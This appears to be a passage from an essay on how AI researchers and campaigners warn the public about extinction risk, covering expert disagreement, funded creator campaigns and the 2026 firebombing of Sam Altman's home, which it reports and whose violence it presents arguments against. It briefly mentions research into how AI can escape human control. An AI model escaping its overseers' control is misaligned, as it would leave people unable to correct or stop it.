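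LeCun said "rarely", so a few famous exceptions don't refute him. The employees' letter of July 2026 is a better test, but it isn't decisive. More than a thousand people at AI companies signed it, but they were a small minority of the staff. Some of them weren't terrified, and other employees may have been terrified without signing. In any case, the people who build a technology aren't always the best judges of its dangers.

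Bengio told Owen that people exaggerate his disagreement with LeCun. He thinks they both accept that an existential catastrophe is possible, but differ on when it could happen and whether industry could contain it. LeCun himself uses much harsher words, but if Bengio's description is accurate, LeCun objects mainly to telling the public that the danger is close and that companies can't handle it.

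Neil Chilson objects to the certainty. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), published in *Reason*, he writes that the claim that superintelligence will inevitably kill everyone needs extraordinary evidence because it is extraordinary, and that he doesn't find such evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. An argument with many steps needs each step to be very secure. If it has five independent steps and each is 80 percent likely, the conclusion is only 33 percent likely. That is a good reason to reject "inevitably", but Bengio would still consider a 33 percent chance of extinction more than enough reason to warn the public.

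To someone who thinks the risk is negligible, even an honest and moving talk about it is a mistake, because it frightens people for nothing and may lead to bad laws. Answering that objection takes a better argument about AI rather than better speaking.

### From officials to YouTube

For about a decade, donors who feared AI mostly tried to persuade powerful institutions. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants, according to the Inquirer, and many of the people they supported went to work in laboratories, universities, think tanks and the US government. One advantage of this approach is that an official can spend an hour on the off-switch problem and ask about its assumptions. Another is that a few hundred well-placed people can change a policy without winning over 100 million voters.

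But those people also needed public support to act. A minister who privately fears AI has trouble restraining a rich industry when few voters have asked for restraint. By 2025 and 2026, some groups had decided that the greater need was now for communication. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic's security team in 2022 and founded Palisade Research to study how AI can escape human control. He later concluded that there was plenty of such research and too few people explaining it. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, spoke of a "massive awareness gap".

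Political conditions had changed too. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who agree on very little, had both endorsed a declaration about AI that included a call to keep humans in charge. Their support came from broader anger at AI companies, and the Inquirer noted that such allies may not share the fear of extinction.

The new approach pays people who already have audiences. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it started a digital media programme in 2025, and plans to spend $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million a year for this one programme, far less than the older effort's hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, or at least $20 million a year. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60 percent of what they made was about AI's effects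 on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

Ladish told the fellows to forget terms like "recursive self-improvement". He had practised on strangers in bars and airports, and they wanted to hear more when he said, "I think we might all die." This is an even shorter version of Soares's advice, and the evidence for it again comes from one man's conversations.

Paying someone else to give a warning creates an honesty problem that a researcher speaking at TED doesn't have. Hank Green made a sponsored video with ControlAI, but told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views. A presenter can accurately explain a risk he doubts, but viewers who trust Green may take his involvement as a sign that he is worried.

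### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a gate. Nobody was hurt. In a *Criminal Complaint* (2026), the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos alleges that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

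The man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (SFist, *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House*, 2026). In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (Rodríguez, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*, 2026).

People began assigning blame within hours. Altman suggested a connection between the attack and an unflattering magazine profile of him, a link that Mother Jones (2026) called unsubstantiated. Lehane accused people he called "doomers" of having a very dark view of humanity, and said such ideas "do have consequences" when people spread them. He also criticised those who promise that everyone will soon be living by the beach. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and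 Soares's book. Lehane's company had reasons to want quieter critics, and had subpoenaed some of them over the previous year, according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*.

The evidence on motive points to a fear of extinction. Villalobos describes a three-part document that police found on Moreno-Gama. One part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", and in another he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. The Inquirer reported that a Substack account in his name had posted about the book. If the document is his, he probably chose Altman because he had come to believe what many researchers, including Altman, had said in public. Mental illness could explain why he acted on the belief when others didn't.

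Millions of Americans tell pollsters that AI will probably wipe out humanity, and almost none of them attack anyone. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of violence related to AI. Around the same time, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a sign that read "no data centers". That is a more local grievance, and it could arise without warnings from TED speakers.

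Robert Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, distinguished moral responsibility from causation, which Lehane and Krishnan had conflated. He argued that speakers aren't morally responsible for crimes they neither wanted nor encouraged, but that it is still fair to ask whether certain kinds of speech make such crimes more likely. Conscientious speakers could use the answer to improve what they say. He saw no reason to treat Yudkowsky's arguments as a bigger cause than the impression that rich people were blocking political action. Greg Brockman, for example, had given $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation.

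Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages over about two years on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a campaign group. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, that moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous one, and that he had never attended an event. It also argued that without organised peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone. That may be true, but this case can't show it, because he had found a peaceful movement and barely took part. Nobody knows how many other people such groups have calmed down.

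The newsletter Dossier challenged the warnings by asking, if extinction is even modestly likely and petitions keep failing, when sticking to democratic methods becomes a moral failure. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky answers that violence wouldn't work. If one company closed, others would buy its chips, and if one researcher disappeared, someone else would make a different discovery a few months later. He argues that only a worldwide ban could help, and that violence makes one less likely by losing public sympathy. He compares a desperate campaigner to the parent of a child with cancer who considers killing puppies, which wouldn't cure the cancer however certain the diagnosis.

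One weakness of this argument is that it depends on the listener's estimate of what might work. Yudkowsky concedes that stopping some AI research would delay the end slightly, and a desperate person might think the delay worthwhile. Moreno-Gama had apparently accepted a similar argument. According to Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026), months before the attack he told a podcast's producers that he had considered violence against technology executives, but said in a recorded interview that it was "not practical". If the charges are true, he later changed his mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, also makes the practical objection, but adds that violence would be immoral even if it were effective, which a speaker can say in one sentence.

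### What perfect data would leave open

Ideal experiments could show exactly how each version of a warning changes people's beliefs, moods and votes. They could test Soares's claim that sounding ashamed makes listeners dismiss a warning, answer the forum readers' question about whether Yudkowsky had polarised the public, and measure how often a warning leads to despair. But they would struggle to show whether a warning leads to violence, because an effect on one listener in 100 million is too rare for any experiment to detect.

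Even with data on which talks persuade people, LeCun and Yudkowsky would still disagree, because such data is not evidence about what a superintelligence would do. People who agree about the danger but favor different remedies would also disagree about how blunt to be. Suppose a mild talk gets 60 people in 100 to support safety tests, while a blunt one gets 40 to support a worldwide ban. Someone who thinks tests would prevent most disasters should give the mild talk, but Yudkowsky should give the blunt one, since he has called anything less than a ban "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder.

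The hardest case is a researcher who privately agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger but thinks the mild talk would save more lives. She should give the mild talk if her main duty is to prevent the disaster. But if she owes the public her honest opinion, she shouldn't hide how worried she is, even if she loses 20 supporters as a result. She could try to do both by stating her real estimate and then asking only for the tests, though some listeners will wonder why she wants so little.

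The duty of honesty also limits how alarming a researcher can be. The experimenters might find that audiences respond best to a firm date, such as extinction by 2030. If she thinks that date is unlikely, she can't use it and still follow Soares's advice to say what she believes.
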